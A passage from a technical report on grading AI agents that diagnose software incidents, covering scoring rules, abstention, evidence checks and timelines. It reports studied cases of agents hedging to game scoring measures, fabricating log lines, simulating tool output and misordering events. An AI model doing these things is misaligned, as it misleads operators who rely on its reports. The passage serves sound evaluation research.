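Both benchmarks show the agent the allowed labels. Xu and colleagues do this so that differences in wording don't count as errors. A closed list makes grading easy and repeatable, but it turns an open question into a multiple-choice one. The agent learns which kinds of fault the experimenters injected and how detailed the answer should be. Unlike engineers in a real outage, who have no such list, it can test each entry and choose the best remaining option, even if it would never have thought of that fault unaided.

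The labels can influence the investigation well before the final answer. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, a language model used *OpenRCA*'s lists of components and reasons to help decide how to detect anomalies in each metric. The benchmark's rules allow this, since every system receives the same lists. Neither benchmark's paper compares scores with and without the lists, so the size of the advantage is unknown. An experiment could estimate it by giving one group of agents the lists at the start and another group the lists only after they finish investigating.

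Closed lists also introduce grading errors. An agent may find the fault but choose a neighbouring label because two entries overlap or none describes its finding well. It may also pick the right label for a poor reason. *Cloud-OpsBench*, for example, has a fault type named "OOMKilled". In the payments incident, an agent could copy that word from the container's status without discovering that someone had lowered the memory limit. Copying fails when the injected fault is a memory leak, because leaks have a separate label, but when it succeeds, the match is no evidence that the agent ruled out a leak.

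With free text, the agent describes the fault in its own words, and a person or program then maps the description to a label. This is closer to real work, but the mapping may reject a correct paraphrase, such as "payments was given too little RAM", or credit a wrong or vague answer. For example, a keyword search for "payments" would accept "checkout is at fault and payments is healthy". A language model can interpret such sentences more sensibly, but its judgments also need to be checked.

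A closed list of labels does not always remove the mapping step. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, the diagnosing agent received the allowed labels, but a second agent still converted its predictions into them before scoring. An error in that conversion could raise or lower the diagnosis's score.

A closed list of labels is better for comparing agents on the same cases because every answer goes through the same simple comparison. To estimate how an agent would do without hints, the grader should collect free text first and map it to labels afterwards. The mapper should see the description and the list of labels but not the answer key, since knowing the answer makes it tempting to read "memory trouble in payments" as "memory limit set too low". The mapper also needs a "no match" option, or every vague answer will get a label that the agent never gave.

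## How should a list of several suspects be scored?

An agent that is unsure of the cause may submit several suspects. Suppose an agent in the invented payments incident has seen checkout's requests time out but has not yet read any container status. It knows there is only one cause, and it believes the cause lies in payments with probability 0.5, in the cart service with probability 0.3 and in shipping with probability 0.2. It could name payments alone or all three. The evidence is the same either way, but several common measures give the longer answer a much higher expected score. These measures therefore encourage hedging, which means naming more suspects, or vaguer ones, than the evidence supports in order to raise the expected score.

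### What the common measures pay for extra names

The table defines six measures for a single case. The last three columns give the agent's expected score if it names only its first suspect, its first two, or all three, starting with the one it thinks most likely.

| Measure | Score in one case | One name | Two names | Three names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A@3 (top-3 accuracy) | 1 if the true cause is among the first three names, otherwise 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
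| Avg@3 | Mean of A@1, A@2 and A@3 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 divided by the position of the true cause, or 0 if it is absent | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Recall | Share of the true causes that the agent named | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Precision | Share of the agent's names that are true causes | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0 if both are 0 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

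Under A@3, the full list is certain to contain the cause, so it scores twice as much as payments alone. Avg@3 and reciprocal rank give less credit when the cause is further down the list, but the full list still scores (0.5 + 0.8 + 1.0) / 3 = 0.77 under Avg@3 and 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.72 under reciprocal rank. None of these measures subtracts anything for a wrong name, so an agent gets the best score by always filling the list, even with components it has no information about.

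Precision has the opposite effect, and F1 falls in between. With one true cause, a list of *n* names that includes it has an F1 of 2/(*n* + 1). Adding a second name raises the expected F1 if the agent thinks it is more than half as likely as the first. Here 0.3 is more than half of 0.5, so F1 slightly favours naming both payments and cart.

Ranking measures are still standard in the field. *CausalRCA* (2022), *RCAEval* (2024) and *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026) all report A@1, A@3 and Avg@5. For incidents with several causes, *RCAEval* counts the true causes among the first *k* names and divides by *k* or by the number of true causes, whichever is smaller. If payments and cart had both failed, a list that put payments first and omitted cart would score 1 under A@1 but 0.5 under A@3.

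List length can change which method scores better. *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, by Bi and colleagues, compares two methods on its 90 screened cases. RCA-Agent, the agent released with *OpenRCA*, always returns one suspect. NSigma, a statistical method, ranks every component by how far its metrics depart from normal. RCA-Agent put a true cause first more often, in 43.3% of cases against 38.9%. NSigma scored higher on reciprocal rank, at 47.5% against 41.9%, because that measure also gives partial credit for causes ranked second to fifth. Even a random ranking scored 12.0% on reciprocal rank, compared with 5.5% for putting a true cause first. Some of the extra credit is deserved, since a good second guess is informative, but RCA-Agent could not receive any with only one suspect.

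Bi and colleagues report only top-1 accuracy because the methods they compared returned lists of different lengths. Their simplest agents returned between one and five names, another method returned about 14, and the statistical methods ranked every candidate.

One way to stop agents from gaining an advantage by submitting longer lists is to require the same number of suspects from each. Riddell and colleagues ask for a ranked list of *k* hypotheses, each with a component, a fault type, a propagation path and a justification. But an agent that is certain the fault is in payments still has to add suspects it does not believe in, so its list looks the same as one from an agent that is guessing.

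### *ITBench-AA* and the cost of a wrong name

Another remedy is to let agents choose the length of the list and penalize them for naming wrong suspects. *ITBench-AA*, which Artificial Analysis and IBM launched in May 2026, does this on 59 Kubernetes incidents, 40 public and 19 private. Each incident is a snapshot of alerts, events, logs, metrics, request traces and a map of the application. An agent searches the snapshot with shell commands for at most 100 turns and submits the smallest set of independent root causes that explains the incident. Every model attempts each incident three times.

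The score for one attempt is:

- 0, if the agent misses any true cause;
- otherwise, true positives / (true positives + false positives), which is the precision of the list.

The headline figure in *ITBench-AA*, "average precision at full recall", is the mean over all 177 attempts. It is easy to confuse with the "average precision" used in search-engine research, which averages over positions in a ranking, but the order of the suspects does not affect the *ITBench-AA* score.

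Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* defines a false positive as a submitted name that matches nothing in the answer key or matches an entry that is not a root cause. A language model does the matching but does not award the score. It leaves a name unmatched if no explicit identifier supports the match. Equivalent names, such as a pod and its deployment, count once. The agent has to supply reasoning and evidence for every name, but the scoring formula uses neither.

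Downstream symptoms also count as false positives. The instructions tell the agent to leave out anything whose failure is explained by something else on the list. If an exhausted memory quota keeps pods from starting, the agent should list the quota but not the degraded deployment.

Under this rule, the uncertain agent in the payments incident has an expected score of 0.5 if it names one suspect, 0.8 / 2 = 0.4 if it names two and 1.0 / 3 = 0.33 if it names three. As long as there is exactly one true cause, extra names never raise the expected score, because the expected score for naming the *n* most likely suspects is the average of their probabilities, which cannot exceed the highest one. Extra names don't lower the score if the suspects are equally likely. For example, if the agent gave payments and cart 0.5 each, its expected score would be 0.5 whether it named one or both.

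At launch, Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest with 47%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 46% and Qwen3.7 Max with 42%. Longer investigations did not lead to higher scores. GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns per task, while Gemma 4 31B took 58 and scored 37%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 and scored 30%. Artificial Analysis and IBM attribute this to false positives, saying that models that investigated for too long tended to add symptoms that occurred at the same time, or the machinery that had injected the fault, to their list of suspects.

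The averages alone cannot confirm this explanation. A model could score 30% by always finding every cause but listing two or three wrong names with each, or by answering perfectly in 30% of attempts and missing a cause in the rest. The first case calls for shorter lists of suspects, while the second calls for better diagnosis. To distinguish them, a benchmark should also publish the share of attempts with full recall and the mean precision within those attempts.

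Scores have risen since the launch. On 28 November 2026, the leaderboard on Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page listed GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2%, Step 5 Preview second with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash third with 52.5%. The gap between the first two equals about one perfect answer in 177 attempts, which is too small to rank them. GPT-6 Astra took the fewest turns, 12.9 per task, but was not among the top three.

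### When the agent does not know how many causes there are

The *ITBench-AA* rule can reward hedging when an incident may have more than one cause. Suppose the agent assigns probability 1 to payments being a cause and probability *q* to cart being a second, independent cause.

If it names only payments, it earns 1 when cart is innocent and 0 when cart is guilty, because it has then missed a true cause. Its expected score is 1 − *q*. If it names both, it earns 1 when cart is guilty and 1/2 when cart is innocent, so it expects *q* + (1 − *q*)/2 = (1 + *q*)/2. Naming both is better when

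(1 + *q*)/2 > 1 − *q*, which means *q* > 1/3.

At *q* = 0.4, cart is probably not a cause by the agent's estimate, but naming it raises the expected score from 0.6 to 0.7, because missing a cause reduces the score to zero while naming a wrong one only lowers it. With *m* certain causes, the threshold for adding another suspect is a probability of 1/(*m* + 2), which falls as *m* grows. With two certain causes the threshold is 25%, so adding a third suspect with a 30% probability raises the expected score.

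Under F1, the score falls to 2/3 whether the agent misses cart or names it wrongly, so the agent gains from adding cart only if *q* exceeds 1/2. The threshold is also 1/2 under an exact-set rule, which gives credit only if the named set and the true set are identical. *OpenRCA 2.0* reports this kind of score. F1 therefore discourages unlikely second causes better than the *ITBench-AA* rule does, although it was more lenient when the agent knew there was only one cause.

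How much this incentive matters in *ITBench-AA* depends on how often agents are unsure how many causes there are. The instructions do not state the number and allow several entries if the causes are independent. They tell the agent to include only entities with qualifying evidence. An agent that follows them closely may therefore ignore the incentive, but one trained to maximise the score would have a reason to learn to respond to it.

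### Asking for probabilities

A grader can remove the incentive by asking the agent how likely each suspect is. The agent divides a total probability of 1 among the suspects, and the grader applies one of two standard formulas. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the true cause, and higher is better. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the true cause and 0 for every other suspect, and lower is better.

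The next table shows what the agent expects from four different statements if it really believes 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Stated for payments, cart, shipping | Expected logarithmic score | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (its real beliefs) | −1.03 | 0.62 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −1.10 | 0.67 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | −1.55 | 0.87 |
| 1, 0, 0 | −∞ | 1.00 |

The honest statement is best under both formulas, and this is true of any beliefs. For the Brier score the reason takes one line of algebra. If the agent believes *p*ᵢ and states *s*ᵢ for each suspect *i*, its expected score is

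1 − Σ*p*ᵢ² + Σ(*s*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)².

The agent's statement affects only the last term, which is smallest when every *s*ᵢ equals *p*ᵢ. The score gets worse if the agent spreads probability over more suspects than the evidence supports or is overconfident.

Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is infinite if the agent gives the true cause a probability of zero, so graders usually set a minimum probability, such as 0.01. The agent also needs an entry for "something else" in case the true cause is missing from its list. If an incident can have several causes at once, the probabilities no longer have to add up to 1, and the grader should ask for a separate probability for each component and score each as a yes-or-no forecast.

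Confidence values may be more useful to a grader than to an engineer. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) studied model-written reports on failed nightly tests at the company Westermo, and practitioners found the confidence values hard to interpret.

### When should an agent decline to answer?

A simpler scheme gives 1 point for the true cause and takes away *c* points for each wrong name. A suspect with probability *p* is then worth *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points on average, so the agent should name it only if

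*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

With *c* = 1/3 the threshold is 25%, so the agent in the payments incident should name payments (0.5) and cart (0.3) but not shipping (0.2). Whether to name a suspect depends only on that suspect's probability, so the threshold is the same whether the incident has one cause or several. The grader can choose *c* to set how strict the lists are.

The same reasoning covers an agent that has to give one answer or abstain. If abstaining earns *a* points, answering is better when *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) > *a*, which gives

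*p* > (*a* + *c*)/(1 + *c*).

Ordinary right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for abstaining (*a* = 0) and no penalty for a wrong answer (*c* = 0). The confidence threshold for answering is then zero, so any guess beats abstaining. If a wrong answer loses 1 point and abstaining earns nothing, the agent should answer when it is more than 50% confident. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the threshold rises to 75%. With *c* = 1 and *a* = 0.2, the threshold is 60%, so the agent that gives payments a probability of 0.5 should abstain.

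The agent must be told these values before it starts, or the test partly measures how well it guesses the grading rule. Any credit for abstaining also creates a new baseline, because an agent can earn *a* on every case by abstaining without investigating.

### A production system that abstains

*The Abstention Protocol* (Gaikwad and Pandey, OSDI 2026) describes what happened when Microsoft let an automatic diagnosis system in its Azure cloud abstain. The system, CoreSec, uses fixed rules, not a language model, to look for faulty cables and switches in data-centre networks.

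Some network hardware is always faulty, and most of these faults have nothing to do with the incident under investigation. Azure's earlier system added up weighted warning signals for each cable and switch and named the one with the highest total as the cause. Background faults always added to the totals, so the system named a cause even when the network was not at fault. Its false-positive rate was 18–22%.

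CoreSec does not compute a total score. Its engineers decide in advance what role each source of evidence plays. For a cable between a server and its switch, for example, CoreSec abstains if the server's own connection signal is missing or out of date. Rising error counts on the cable have to be consistent with a fault, but they cannot prove one on their own. CoreSec repeats the analysis for 16 minutes as new data arrive. If the evidence is still missing or contradictory, it hands the incident to an engineer with a summary of what it could not establish.

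The false-positive rate fell below 1% over three years and more than 700,000 incidents. Abstentions fell from 10% of incidents in the first quarter to 1.5% in the latest six months, mainly because engineers added monitoring where abstentions clustered. Gaikwad and Pandey count every abstention as a miss, so their result depends as much on the low abstention rate as on the low error rate.

The accuracy figures rely on causes that engineers assigned after each incident, often after seeing CoreSec's answer, and nobody ran a blinded review. Gaikwad and Pandey acknowledge this but argue that the improvement is too large for this bias alone to explain. They also cite an 80% fall in mistaken repairs and a 40% fall in customer complaints as independent evidence. The complaints figure is not fully independent, because it covers complaints that postmortem reviews had linked to a wrong diagnosis.

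It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from abstaining. The old system's error rate comes from earlier measurements, not a rerun on the same incidents, and the paper reports no test of the old system with an abstention threshold. Gaikwad and Pandey argue that a threshold on a single total could not distinguish missing evidence from conflicting evidence.

Operators repeatedly told Gaikwad and Pandey that a confident wrong diagnosis takes twenty minutes to disprove before the real work starts, which helps in choosing a value for *c*. If we assume that a correct diagnosis saves an hour, a wrong one wastes a third as much time as a correct one saves, so *c* = 1/3 and the system should answer above 25% confidence. If a correct diagnosis saves only five minutes, *c* = 4 and the threshold is 80%. The threshold should be higher still if the diagnosis triggers an automatic repair, because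 a wrong repair can make the incident worse.

### Cases with no fault and cases with no answer

In a test run with no injected fault, such as the control run in *Causely*, every named suspect is wrong. The grader needs a separate rule for such a run, such as 1 point for "no fault" and 0 for any named component, because the usual measures don't work. Reciprocal rank is zero for every answer, including "no fault", since there is no true cause. Precision at full recall becomes zero divided by zero if the agent submits an empty list.

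A benchmark should also report the false-alarm rate on healthy runs separately. If it has 90 faulty runs and 10 healthy ones, an agent that reports a fault in every run loses at most ten percentage points for its false alarms, so the overall average barely shows the problem.

An agent that answers "no fault" is making a claim about the system, which the telemetry may contradict, while one that answers "cannot tell" is making a claim about the evidence. An agent that crashes or runs out of time makes neither claim. Bi and colleagues score every case without an answer as zero. That is reasonable for their 90 cases, which all contain a fault, but it gives an agent that abstains the same score as one that never finished.

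*Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) treats "cause undetermined" as an answer that can be right or wrong. AI investigators read each case file piece by piece, then either close the case with a cause or leave it open and name what is missing. The main test uses 64 cases drawn from transport accidents, chemical accidents and vehicle defects. Official investigators left the cause undetermined in 41 of them. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the reference cause in 84% of cases, but it also closed 17 of the 41 cases that should have stayed open.

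The researchers score the decision by balanced accuracy, which averages how often the model closes cases that should close and how often it leaves open those that should stay open. Always closing and never closing both score 50%. But a rule based only on which organisation investigated the case scores 83.0%, since some organisations nearly always find a cause and others rarely do. A benchmark of injected faults would have the same weakness if, say, all its unanswerable cases came from one application.

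Their second test is harder to pass by recognising the type of case. They remove the evidence that supports a conclusion and compare the result with a version of the same case that has lost an equal number of other items. A small model they had trained for this task closed cases 26 percentage points less often without the supporting evidence than in the comparison version. For Gemini the difference was only 7 points. The same test would work on a recorded snapshot of the payments incident. If the container status, the memory limit and anything else that gives the cause away are deleted, an agent that still reports a lowered memory limit is guessing.

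### What an engineer can do with a short list

*CausalRCA* points out that ranked lists help operators narrow down the candidates quickly, which is a practical reason to use them despite the hedging problem. On Fang and colleagues' benchmark, for example, SimpleRCA seldom ranked the true cause first but usually had it in the top five. An engineer who can check five services in a few minutes would find that list useful, but top-1 accuracy alone would not reflect this.

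When an engineer checks suspects in the order listed, the number of checks needed to reach the cause is a better guide than reciprocal rank. If payments, cart and shipping have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of being the cause, checking them in that order takes 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7 checks on average. Each step down the list adds one check, but reciprocal rank falls by 0.5 between first and second place and by only 0.05 between fourth and fifth.

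The argument for crediting a correct lower-ranked suspect assumes that a person checks the list. A correct second suspect doesn't help software that restarts or reconfigures whatever the agent names first, so A@1 or a score that allows abstention is the right measure for that use. For a human reader, the benchmark can fix the list at three names and report both A@1 and A@3.

A bare list of names also leaves most of the work to the engineer. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* reports that practitioners at Westermo valued relevant log evidence even when they rejected the proposed cause, but that plausible wrong conclusions could misdirect them. In the payments incident, the answer "payments, because its containers keep dying with the status OOMKilled" gives the engineer a claim to confirm or rule out within a minute, provided the agent actually found that status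 in the telemetry.

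## Do the quoted logs, metrics and timestamps match the record?

Agents often support a diagnosis with evidence, such as a log line, a metric value or the time of an event. A program can check this evidence because the test system's telemetry is still available after the run. The check is useful even when the agent names the right cause. In the payments incident, an agent could correctly blame a low memory limit but cite a made-up log line. A grader that compared only the component and fault type with the answer key would give this report full marks.

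### Looking up each claim

The check takes five steps:

1. Split the report into claims that can each be true or false on their own. "Payments crashed twice after its limit fell to 128 MiB" contains a number of crashes, a memory limit and an order of events.
2. Find the source of each claim. This is easiest if the agent has to cite the tool call that returned the evidence. Otherwise, the program searches by component and time.
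3. Look for the log line, or recompute the metric from the raw data for the same period.
4. Mark the claim as found, altered, absent or uncheckable. "Absent" means that the source is complete and does not contain the item. "Uncheckable" means that the source is missing or the claim is too vague to test.
5. Note whether any of the agent's tool calls returned the evidence.

Suppose the agent in the payments incident has read the container status, the memory metric and checkout's log, but has not opened the payments service's configuration.

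| Claim in the report | What the record contains | Result | Did a tool call return it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments containers have the status "OOMKilled" | The same status | Found | Yes |
| Payments used 99% of its memory limit | 98.6% | Found, after rounding | Yes |
| The limit is 128 MiB | 128 MiB | Found | No |
| Checkout logged "payment timed out after 500 ms" | "payment timed out after 5000 ms" | Altered | Yes, with 5000 ms |
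| Payments logged "FATAL: cannot allocate buffer" | No such line | Absent | No |
| Customers switched to a competitor | Nothing about this | Uncheckable | No |

The invented "FATAL" line is plausible because programs often log an error when they run out of memory. But here the operating system kills the process, usually before it can write anything.

The simplest score is the share of claims that the record supports. *DeepFaith* (2026) defines faithfulness this way for model-written reports on multi-stage cyberattacks. The report above would score 3 out of 6, or 50%, or 3 out of 5, or 60%, if the grader left out the uncheckable claim. An agent can raise this share by adding trivial claims. With six more correct readings of healthy services, the report would score 9 out of 12, or 75%, and would still contain the invented line. A grader should therefore also publish the number of altered and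 absent claims.

This check needs a report that contains evidence, which many benchmarks, including *Cloud-OpsBench*, don't ask for.

### Evidence in the record and evidence the agent retrieved

The claim about the 128 MiB limit is true, but the agent never read the configuration. It may have guessed a common value or picked up the number from a trace of the injection. The program should therefore search both the complete record of the incident and the agent's trajectory. If the evidence is in both, the agent had a basis for the claim. If it is only in the complete record, the claim is true but the agent had no basis for it, and if it is in neither, the agent invented it.

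Evidence can also be in the trajectory but not in the archived record. On a live system, a pod may disappear after the agent queries it but before the grader saves the telemetry. The grader should then accept that the agent saw the evidence.

Both searches are straightforward in *Cloud-OpsBench* because Wang and colleagues keep the recorded tool responses and the trajectory. On a live system, the grader has to save the telemetry before the clean-up, or it cannot tell an invented log line from a real one that was deleted.

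The trajectory has to come from the software that runs the agent, because a model can write text that looks like tool output. Riddell and colleagues give the example of a model that writes that it cannot call its tools, assumes the log shows "connection refused", and later treats that assumption as an observation. A program can detect this by checking whether a real tool call returned the text.

### Paraphrase, rounding, truncated output and absent events

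Words in quotation marks should match the record exactly, apart from spacing and marked omissions. Many log lines combine fixed text with values that change, such as a duration or a request number. Riddell and colleagues used Drain, a log-parsing program, to separate the two when preparing logs for their agents. A grader can do the same and mark a quotation as altered if the fixed text matches but a value does not, such as when 500 ms in the log becomes 5000 ms in the quotation.

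If a postmortem describes the record without quotation marks, the wording can differ as long as the component, the event, the direction of change and any numbers stay the same. For example, "Payments kept running out of memory" is a fair paraphrase of repeated "OOMKilled" statuses. An exact text search cannot find this match, so a person or a language model has to judge it.

The program can accept a reported number if the recorded value rounds to it at the stated precision. A recorded 98.6% supports "99%" but not "98%". The program should also account for units, since 128 MiB is about 134 MB. The method of calculation can make a larger difference. A service's processor load might peak at 95% in a minute in which it averages 40%, so the program should recompute the figure the way the agent's query did.

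Truncated output causes errors in counts. If a tool shows the first 100 lines of a 400-line log, an agent may report "only three errors" when the full log contains 47. The grader should check the count against the full log, but also keep the output exactly as the agent received it, to distinguish a misreading from an accurate count of incomplete data. Riddell and colleagues shortened their logs by keeping only the first of many repeated messages from a component, so their agents could quote such a message but could not know how often it recurred.

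A claim that something did not happen requires a different search. One error line refutes "payments logged no errors", but to confirm the claim, the program has to search the complete log for the period and check that logging was working. The agent must also have run a query that would have returned any errors. One *Cloud-OpsBench* tool, for example, summarizes only log lines that match patterns for errors, exceptions and failures, so an empty result doesn't rule out a warning about low memory. Wang and colleagues also limit the stored logs to the period between the health check before the injection and the confirmation of the symptom, so the program can't check a claim about the previous day.

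### Checking a timeline

A report could give any of several times as the start of an incident. In the payments incident, it could be when the memory limit drops (the fault start), when the first checkout request times out (the first symptom for customers) or when the alert fires (detection). A grader should ask for each of these by name, because the correct time for one is wrong for the others. The injection record gives the fault start and the alert log gives the detection time, but the grader needs a rule for identifying the first symptom, such as using the first failed customer request.

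The method in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* estimates a start time partly from metric readings that crossed a threshold. Such a reading shows when a symptom became visible in that metric, which may be well after the fault began. With a slow memory leak, the gap could be hours.

To score a whole timeline, a grader can proceed as follows:

1. Extract each event from the report with its component and time.
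2. Convert all times to one time zone. If every event is off by exactly one hour, the report contains one time-zone error, and the grader should count it once.
3. Correct for clocks that disagree. A service cannot receive a request before another service sends it, so request traces can reveal the difference between two clocks. The grader should keep the original times as well. Fang and colleagues inject clock errors as faults, and in those cases a corrected clock would hide the symptom.
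4. Match the events to those in the answer key and apply a tolerance. This should not be finer than the telemetry, since a metric sampled once a minute can't date an event to the second.
5. Calculate coverage, time error and order separately.

The next table compares the record of the payments incident with an agent's timeline that reverses two events.

| Event | Recorded time | Reported time | Error |
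|---|---|---|---|
| Memory limit drops (fault start) | 14:02:00 | 14:02:00 | None |
| First payments container dies | 14:02:40 | 14:04:00 | 80 seconds late |
| First checkout request times out (first symptom for customers) | 14:04:10 | 14:03:00 | 70 seconds early |
| Alert fires (detection) | 14:07:00 | 14:07:00 | None |

Coverage is 100% because the report includes all four events. The mean time error is (0 + 80 + 70 + 0) / 4 = 37.5 seconds, and two of the four times are correct within a tolerance of one minute. The report puts five of the six possible pairs of events in the right order, for an order score of 83%.

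The reversed pair is a more serious mistake than the 83% suggests. If checkout had failed before any payments container died, the crashes could not have caused the first timeouts, and an engineer might suspect that checkout had overloaded payments. Widening the tolerance to two minutes would hide the mistake, because all four times would then count as correct. The grader should list reversed pairs individually, especially where the report claims that one event caused the other. It should skip pairs closer together than the uncertainty of the clocks.

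Order scores can also favour short timelines. A report that lists only the limit drop and the alert has its one pair in the right order, but its coverage is only 50%.

### Evaluations of model-written timelines

Two evaluations of model-written incident timelines come from computer security. In *GenDFIR* (2024), the language model Llama 3.1 writes timeline reports on cyber incidents, and the accuracy score is the share of facts in a report that are correct. The score counts both facts from the incident's recorded events and facts the model adds from general knowledge, so a correct textbook statement about attacks can raise the score without describing the incident.

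*DeepFaith* calculates the share of events whose timestamps appear in a list of key timestamps, and separately requires the times to be in chronological order. These rules can miss swapped timestamps. Suppose a report on the payments incident stated that checkout timed out at 14:02:00 and that the memory limit dropped at 14:04:10. Both timestamps are on the list and in order, but each belongs to the other event. The faithfulness score could catch the error if it treated each event and its time as one claim. Another rule, that the stages of an attack must not go backwards, might catch a similar mistake in an attack report. The formulas do not penalise a report for omitting an important event.

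Both evaluations concern cyberattacks rather than injected software faults, so they do not show how accurately agents reconstruct an incident whose fault is known. The closest evidence on injected faults comes from Riddell and colleagues, who recorded errors in the order of events but did not score complete timelines.

### How often agents invent evidence

Riddell and colleagues had six open-weight models diagnose injected faults from GAIA and from *OpenRCA*'s online shop. GPT-5 then searched 3,073 of the resulting trajectories for 16 kinds of reasoning failure, three of which concern evidence and time:

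- **Fabricated evidence.** The model cites an alert, metric, log or request trace that is not in the data. GPT-5 had to search up to three times for each cited item and could accept a close match on component, metric and time.
- **Temporal misordering.** The model claims that an event caused something that had already happened. In one example, a database backup that started at 12:20 gets the blame for memory problems that began at 12:15.
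- **Simulated tool output.** The model makes up the result of a tool call and treats it as real.

The models worked in three ways. In the single-pass set-up, they received all the data at once and answered without tools. In ReAct, they alternated between reasoning and tool calls. In Plan-and-Execute, they wrote a plan and then carried it out. *Grounded or Guessing?* (Riddell, 2026), a master's thesis on the same experiments, gives the share of outputs with each failure.

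| Failure | Single pass | ReAct | Plan-and-Execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | 51.8% | 44.1% | 45.1% |
| Temporal misordering | 26.3% | 22.6% | 15.8% |
| Simulated tool output | 0% | 7.1% | 5.6% |

These percentages count outputs, not individual claims. GPT-5 flagged an output if even one item was fabricated in any of the three hypotheses the task asked for. The figures for simulated tool output include milder cases in which the model made up a result but did not rely on it in its final answer.

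The misordering figures are probably too low. GPT-5 was instructed to stop checking a hypothesis as soon as it found fabricated evidence, so it would not have compared the timestamps in that hypothesis. The columns for the three set-ups are also not fully comparable, because one model, DeepSeek-R1, ran only in the single-pass set-up.

Poor retrieval does not explain the fabrication. The prompt contained the alerts in all three set-ups, and the single-pass models also had a complete map of the system but still had the highest fabrication rate. Riddell and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to proprietary models, and the six models they tested are much weaker than the best current ones.

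The researchers found that simulated tool output was associated with correct answers in one agent set-up and with incorrect answers in the other. Under ReAct, outputs with this failure were more than 1.49 times as likely to be correct as outputs without it, while under Plan-and-Execute they were less than 0.22 times as likely.

Much of the contrast may come from execution errors, such as reaching the step limit. These occurred in 68.6% of the Plan-and-Execute outputs with simulated tool results, compared with 7.4% under ReAct. The ReAct result may reflect which models made up tool output, so it is not good evidence that doing so helps. Qwen 3 (4B), for example, used tools to explore the system in only 23.4% of its ReAct runs but was among the more accurate models in that set-up. Since the prompt already contained the alerts, a model could name the right component without calling a tool. But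 in both agent set-ups, outputs with simulated results were less than 0.32 times as likely as other outputs to contain a valid propagation path.

The researchers name four failures as the clearest predictors of a wrong answer: fixing on one hypothesis too early, repeating steps without progress, selecting evidence arbitrarily, and keeping a claim that later evidence contradicts. Fabricated evidence and temporal misordering are not among them, and the researchers show how these two relate to correct answers only in a chart.

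This does not show that fabrication is harmless. An output counted as correct if any of its hypotheses was right, and as fabricated if any of them contained an invented item. The invented item could be in the third hypothesis while the first was correct and well supported. Riddell and colleagues point out this problem for two other failures, and it applies equally here. A better test would compare the correctness of each hypothesis with the evidence given for it. Riddell and colleagues also argue that correct guesses with invented explanations undermine operators' trust, and that poor justification can waste operators' time or lead to a harmful repair.

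### Real evidence that misleads

A quotation can match the record and still not support the diagnosis. Suppose the cart service logs a harmless warning every few seconds, all day. An agent could quote the 14:03 warning as proof that cart caused the payments incident, and the program would mark the quotation as found. A control run without the fault helps here, because if the warning is just as frequent in that run, it is not evidence of the fault.

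Agents can also misread a real metric. Riddell reports such errors in 27.5% to 31.1% of outputs, depending on the set-up. In one example, the model interprets a drop in a memory metric as high memory use. A program can catch this error if the report states the direction of change, but not if the report only quotes the reading and draws the wrong conclusion.

Selective quotation is harder to detect because every quoted item may be correct. An agent could report high processor load on one server and leave out the same reading on an identical server. The program can reveal this omission by retrieving the same metric for similar components and for the period before the fault, but it cannot check for every fact an agent might leave out.

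An agent's own faulty query can also produce a real error message. Suppose the payments service accepts connections on port 50051 and the agent tests port 8080. The tool returns "connection refused", and the agent concludes that someone has set the wrong port. The agent quotes the message accurately from the trajectory, but the test would have failed the same way before the incident.

The connectivity tool in *Cloud-OpsBench* takes the port number as an argument, so an agent there could make this mistake. It could also misread the error or empty result returned for a query outside the stored set. With other tools, an agent may similarly find no pods because it searched the wrong part of the cluster, or no log lines because it used the wrong time zone.

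The grader can catch such errors by comparing the query's arguments with the system's configuration, or by repeating the query on the healthy system. If port 8080 refuses connections there too, the refusal is not evidence of the fault. For this second check, the benchmark would also need to record the same queries before the injection, because a snapshot taken afterwards doesn't show the healthy system. "Port 8080 refused a connection" is true, but the grader should mark "payments refuses connections" as unsupported because it claims more than the agent tested.

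## How does a language model grade the causal story, and how is that grader checked?

Two reports on the invented payments incident could both name payments and a memory limit set too low, and quote only log lines that exist. One explains that the lower limit made the payments containers crash, so checkout's requests went unanswered. The other wrongly claims that checkout failed first and flooded payments with repeated requests until it ran out of memory. Field matching gives both reports full marks, because the two fields record what failed but not how the failure unfolded. Looking up the quotations may not separate them either, since both reports can cite the same crashes and timeouts, and the second is wrong about which caused the other.

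This happens with real incidents too. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) tested a group of diagnostic agents on 12 software incidents in driverless mining trucks. The agents located the faulty file in 10 of them, but in three of those 10, neither of two human experts accepted any of the agents' top three explanations.

Strict matching can also reject good reports when labels overlap, as Clark and colleagues often saw. Grading the causal story therefore requires a reader. When there are thousands of reports, that reader is usually a language model, called a judge.

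### What the judge can be asked to do

The simplest instruction is to give the explanation one overall rating, say from 1 to 5. This takes little effort, but a 3 could mean a correct cause with a vague mechanism or a detailed account of the wrong cause. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026) also warns that judges may favour long answers or apply criteria inconsistently.

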